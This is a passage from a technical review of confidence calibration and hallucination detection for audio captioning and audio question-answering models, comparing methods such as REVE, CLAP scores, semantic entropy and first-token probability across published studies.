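Temperature scaling lowered the average Brier score of mean token probability from 0.132 to 0.068 on AudioCaps and from 0.128 to 0.042 on Clotho. On AudioCaps, the score improved mostly for SPICE and CLAP and barely changed for FENSE and GPT-4. Mahfuz and colleagues explain that SPICE values are low even for decent captions and CLAP similarities are high, so they chose a separate temperature for each measure. A high temperature lowered the confidences towards the SPICE values, and a low one raised them towards the CLAP similarities.

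Matching the average in this way requires no knowledge of which captions are wrong. If SPICE values had a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.12, a program that gave every caption a confidence of 0.17 would have a Brier score of 0.014, the same as the scaled token probabilities. The paper includes neither this comparison nor an AUROC, so it shows that token probabilities can be put on the scale of a chosen correctness measure, but not how well they detect bad captions.

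The two CLAP-based scores agreed best with CLAP's own measure of correctness. Mahfuz and colleagues attribute this to tolerance of easily confused sounds, such as a whirring machine and a helicopter. Another likely reason is that the scores and the correctness measure use the same network, so any quirk of CLAP affects both.

Inverse semantic entropy did badly elsewhere because it was nearly always high. A Brier score of 0.71 against SPICE means that the confidence and SPICE typically differed by 0.84, and since SPICE cannot be negative, the confidence must usually have been at least that large. The paper's formula may contribute to this, because it uses the sum of a caption's token probabilities as the caption's probability, and that sum exceeds 1 for almost any caption of several words.

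In *Semantic-Aware Confidence Calibration for Automated Audio Captioning*, Dunker, Menta and colleagues (2025) report a much larger improvement in calibration. They counted a generated caption for a Clotho clip as correct if its CLAP similarity to the closest human caption was at least 0.6. The expected calibration error was 0.488 with greedy decoding and 0.071 with beam search, which keeps several partial captions and chooses among them at the end.

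The two figures are not directly comparable. Dunker and colleagues set the confidence of every greedy caption to 1.0. Since 51.2% of those captions were correct, the calibration error had to be 1 − 0.512 = 0.488, whatever probabilities the model had computed. For beam search, they took the confidence from a small network trained to predict a caption's quality from the model's hidden states, and they also used the network's output to choose the caption. The experiment therefore changed both the decoding and the source of the confidence. To isolate the effect of decoding, they would have to apply the same network to the greedy captions.

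The learned confidence may be of little use as a detector. It averaged 0.636 and mostly lay between 0.55 and 0.70, while 69.5% of the beam-search captions were correct. Assigning a confidence of 0.695 to every caption would give a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212, the same Brier score that Dunker and colleagues report for their network. This constant confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5, but they report no AUROC for the network to compare with it.

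The result also depends on the definition of a correct caption. With a comparison of sentence meaning in place of CLAP and the same threshold of 0.6, only 50.4% of the same captions counted as correct, and the calibration error rose to 0.133.

### Checking each sound that a caption mentions

A score for a whole caption cannot identify which sound in it is false. In *REVE*, Song, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2-Audio to caption clips from AudioSet, a large collection with labels for the sounds in each clip. They matched words in the captions to AudioSet's classes and counted a mention as false if the clip lacked the matching label. A detector then deleted suspicious mentions.

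The baseline was the probability of the tokens that name the sound. The proposed method, REVE, estimates whether each mentioned sound is present by applying small classifiers, trained on AudioSet labels, to states that the model's audio encoder has already computed. The comparison also included a probe on the language model's hidden states, CLAP, and separate sound-recognition networks such as CED.

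Song and colleagues chose each method's threshold on 500 clips to keep at least 75% of the true mentions, then tested it on 500 others. The share of true mentions kept in the test varied between methods, so the percentages of false mentions removed are not quite comparable. The last column estimates the percentage each method would remove at the same recall as REVE, assuming that the scores of true and false mentions follow normal distributions with equal variance. For REVE, the same assumption gives an AUROC of 0.94, close to the measured 0.930.

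| Detector | True mentions kept | False mentions removed | Estimated removal with 75.6% of true mentions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 81.0% | 33.3% | 40% |
| CLAP | 78.5% | 64.3% | 68% |
| Probe on the language model | 74.7% | 75.5% | 75% |
| REVE | 75.6% | 92.9% | 93% |
| CED-Tiny | 78.6% | 92.7% | 94% |
| CED-Base | 75.8% | 93.8% | 94% |

Token probability removed a third of the false mentions, and would probably have removed about 40% at the same recall as REVE. Its implied AUROC is only about 0.62. Out of 1,000 mentions, 156 were true and 844 false. Pruning by token probability would leave 126 true and 563 false mentions, while REVE would leave 118 true and 60 false.

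A rate of 84% false mentions is implausibly high, and missing labels probably account for some of it. If a clip contains faint footsteps that no annotator marked, a correct mention of footsteps counts as a hallucination. REVE was trained on AudioSet labels, so it could have learned which sounds annotators tend to mark, an advantage that token probability lacked.

In a second test, Song and colleagues mixed recordings of known sounds so that no labels would be missing. REVE had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.901 for CED-Base and 0.821 for CLAP. REVE's AUROC fell from 0.996 with one sound to 0.932 with three, so overlapping sounds also affect detectors that use the recording. They did not report results for token probability in this test, although it would have been a fairer test of token probability than the first.

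REVE needs access to the encoder, but adds only 0.57 milliseconds for a ten-second clip. CED-Base takes 10.32 milliseconds and uses only the recording and the finished caption, so it also works with a closed model.

### CLAP scores as an alternative check

CLAP can score any caption without access to the model that wrote it. Sridhar and colleagues, who proposed it as a measure of hallucination, tested it on 50 Clotho clips. They had a language model paraphrase a human caption of each clip and produce a false version by inserting sounds that a recogniser rated as unlikely. The average CLAP similarity to the human captions was 0.70 for the paraphrases and 0.36 for the false versions. An ordinary sentence-comparison model separated the paraphrases from the false versions almost as well, with averages of 0.86 and 0.54. CLAP did better on sounds that are easily confused. For example, it gave a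 trotting horse and a tapping hand a similarity of 0.65, while the sentence model gave them −0.06.

That test required human captions. *BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the reference-free version. The first part of its benchmark, BRACE-Main, has 2,496 pairs of captions of the same clip for which three people largely agreed on the better caption. The second part, BRACE-Hallucination, has 10,315 pairs of a human caption and a copy in which GPT-4o replaced one noun, such as "woman" with "man" in a caption about laughter.

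The best CLAP-type network reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 70.0 on BRACE-Main and 88.3 on BRACE-Hallucination, so a replaced noun is much easier to catch than the subtler differences between two plausible captions. The networks often missed faint background sounds and were not very sensitive to grammar.

The choice of CLAP network was important, and the better choice depended on the dataset. On AudioCaps, M2D-CLAP scored 91.5 for replaced nouns and MS-CLAP-2022 scored 78.9, but on Clotho, MS-CLAP-2022 scored higher, at 93.5 against 85.0. These networks accept only five to ten seconds of sound, and the usual practice of randomly cropping longer clips makes scores vary between runs. Averaging over overlapping windows removed that variation and raised M2D-CLAP's overall score for replaced nouns from 86.2 to 88.3.

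As with images, choosing between two captions of one clip is easier than flagging a single caption. Suppose a clip of a barking dog has a similarity of 0.55 to its true caption and 0.45 to a false one, and a clip of a humming factory has similarities of 0.35 and 0.25. CLAP picks the true caption both times. But the dog clip's false caption scores higher than the factory clip's true one, so the AUROC over all four captions is 0.75. A user with one caption per recording has to flag single captions, which BRACE does not test. Song and colleagues came closer to testing this by applying one threshold to all clips, and found that CLAP did better than token probability but much worse than the sound-recognition networks.

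GPT-4o's audio model scored 96.4 on BRACE-Hallucination, but GPT-4o also wrote the false captions. The audio model might detect GPT-4o's edits, or a slightly odd noun, without using the audio. Its score on BRACE-Main ranged from 24 to 70 depending on the prompt.

### Audio questions with sampled answers

Kuan and colleagues tested five uncertainty measures on three audio language models and six sets of questions. Four sets test general understanding. MMAU covers speech, music and everyday sounds, MMAR requires several steps of reasoning, MMSU covers details of spoken language, and SAKURA combines facts about a sound with general knowledge. Audio-Hallucination tests whether models report absent sounds, and AQUA-Bench includes questions that cannot be answered from the recording.

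Each cell of the table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Audio Flamingo 3, in that order. All the measures use ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1, except P(True), which is the model's evaluation of its own answer. Predictive entropy is the entropy over complete answers, estimated from the samples. Normalised entropy corrects it for length, and discrete semantic entropy is calculated from counts of the answer options.

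| Questions | Predictive entropy | Normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 0.64, 0.62, 0.72 | 0.69, 0.66, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.85, 0.81, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.78, 0.72 |
| MMAR | 0.59, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.58 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.71, 0.61 |
| MMSU | 0.60, 0.54, 0.61 | 0.69, 0.68, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.71 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.69 |
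| SAKURA | 0.63, 0.63, 0.64 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.71 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.79, 0.69 |
| Audio-Hallucination | 0.66, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.71, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.55, 0.44 |
| AQUA-Bench | 0.55, 0.72, 0.81 | 0.62, 0.75, 0.81 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.71, 0.82 | 0.79, 0.52, 0.89 |

Grouping answers by meaning clearly helped on the four general sets, where semantic entropy averaged 0.76 and normalised entropy 0.64. On the last two sets, semantic entropy again averaged 0.76, but normalised entropy rose to 0.73 and was the best measure for two of the six combinations of model and test.

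P(True) became erratic. It was the best measure on AQUA-Bench for two models but close to guessing for the third. On Audio-Hallucination it was worse than guessing for Audio Flamingo 3, which tended to give its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones. A model that wrongly reports a dog barking may well repeat the error when asked to check its answer.

Kuan and colleagues also divided MMSU into perception and reasoning questions. On the perception questions, normalised entropy had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for semantic entropy. This is a serious weakness of normalised entropy, because mishearing is the kind of error closest to hallucination.

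They then used uncertainty to decide when a model should describe the recording and reason from that description before answering. On MMAU, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 0.71 to 0.76, using 41% of the tokens needed to reason about every question. On MMAR, reasoning about every question lowered accuracy from 0.59 to 0.54, while reasoning only about the uncertain ones lowered it to 0.58.

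### Maximum probability at the first token

The five measures of Kuan and colleagues do not include maximum probability or the top-two margin, and their two token-based entropies depend on the wording of complete answers. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) told four models to begin with the letter of the chosen option, and computed maximum probability and entropy over the whole vocabulary at that first token. They used the same question sets as Kuan and colleagues, except Audio-Hallucination.

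Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which allows a direct comparison of AUROCs.

| Questions | Discrete semantic entropy, Kuan and colleagues | Discrete semantic entropy, Grace and Wang | Normalised entropy, Kuan and colleagues | First-token entropy, Grace and Wang | First-token maximum probability, Grace and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.69 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| MMAR | 0.69 | 0.697 | 0.62 | 0.726 | 0.742 |
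| MMSU | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.69 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| SAKURA | 0.77 | 0.754 | 0.59 | 0.803 | 0.806 |

The studies' results for discrete semantic entropy agree closely, so differences in set-up are unlikely to explain why the token scores differ so much. The more likely reason is where the scores are taken. At the option letter, the whole distribution concerns the choice of answer, while an average over a complete answer also includes harmless variation in wording. Kuan and colleagues concluded that token-level uncertainty is often insufficient, but this holds for their two measures and not for a score at the token that decides the answer.

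Averaged over four models and five sets of questions, maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.740, entropy 0.735 and discrete semantic entropy, which requires ten more answers, 0.708. Maximum probability had a higher AUROC than entropy in 11 of the 20 combinations, a lower one in seven and the same in two. Their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.037, while that of maximum probability ranged from 0.51 to 0.86 across models and sets of questions.

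Grace and Wang also found a flaw in earlier results on AQUA-Bench, where the option to abstain is always the last of five. Audio Flamingo 3 chose the correct answer 19.7% of the time when it was in that position, but 54.5% of the time when it was in the other four. They moved the correct answer through every position and averaged the results. The model's accuracy was then 55.5%, compared with the 18% that Kuan and colleagues reported, and the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy fell from 0.82 to 0.65. The high values for this model in the earlier table may therefore be partly due to its tendency not to choose the last option.

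Maximum probability is also the usual starting point for abstention. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) describes it as the simplest confidence function for audio questions, and *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) uses it for questions about video with sound.

None of these audio studies tests the top-two margin. The only direct evidence about the margin on audio is still Sarkar and Das's AudioCaps result, where it outperformed maximum probability by 0.01. For questions with four or five options, anyone with the first-token probabilities could compute the margin without running the model again.

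### Free answers and missing sound

Grace and Wang removed the answer options from four of the five question sets and had a language model compare each free answer with the reference. Average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. The mean AUROC was 0.697 for semantic entropy over ten sampled answers, 0.694 for the highest token entropy in the answer, and 0.691 for the lowest maximum probability. Entropy at the first token had a lower mean AUROC, 0.679, because a free answer may begin with a word like "the" that is unrelated to the choice.

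Semantic entropy performed almost no better than the uncertainty of the single most uncertain token, although it should have an advantage when an answer can be worded in many acceptable ways. These answers are probably short, which leaves little room to vary the wording without changing the meaning. Full captions leave more room, so the result may not hold for them.

Grace and Wang then removed the recording and kept the question and the options. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, but average entropy rose only slightly, by about 0.2 nats (from 0.7 to 0.9) for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The mean AUROC of entropy fell from 0.735 to 0.634. It fell from 0.722 to 0.549 on SAKURA but only from 0.646 to 0.630 on AQUA-Bench, perhaps because some of the AQUA-Bench questions can be recognized as unanswerable from the text alone.

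The small rise in entropy means that a confident answer is weak evidence that the model used the sound. One remedy is to run the model again on silence and compare the two distributions. Grace and Wang tried a score that adjusts the entropy downward when the recording reduced it and upward when the recording increased it. Its mean AUROC was 0.733, no better than plain entropy. Another score multiplies the probability of the chosen option by the amount the recording added to that probability. It was the best score on SAKURA for every model, reaching 0.863 for Audio Flamingo 3 against 0.771 for maximum probability. On MMAU, however, it was worse than maximum probability for all four models, by 0.10 to 0.24.
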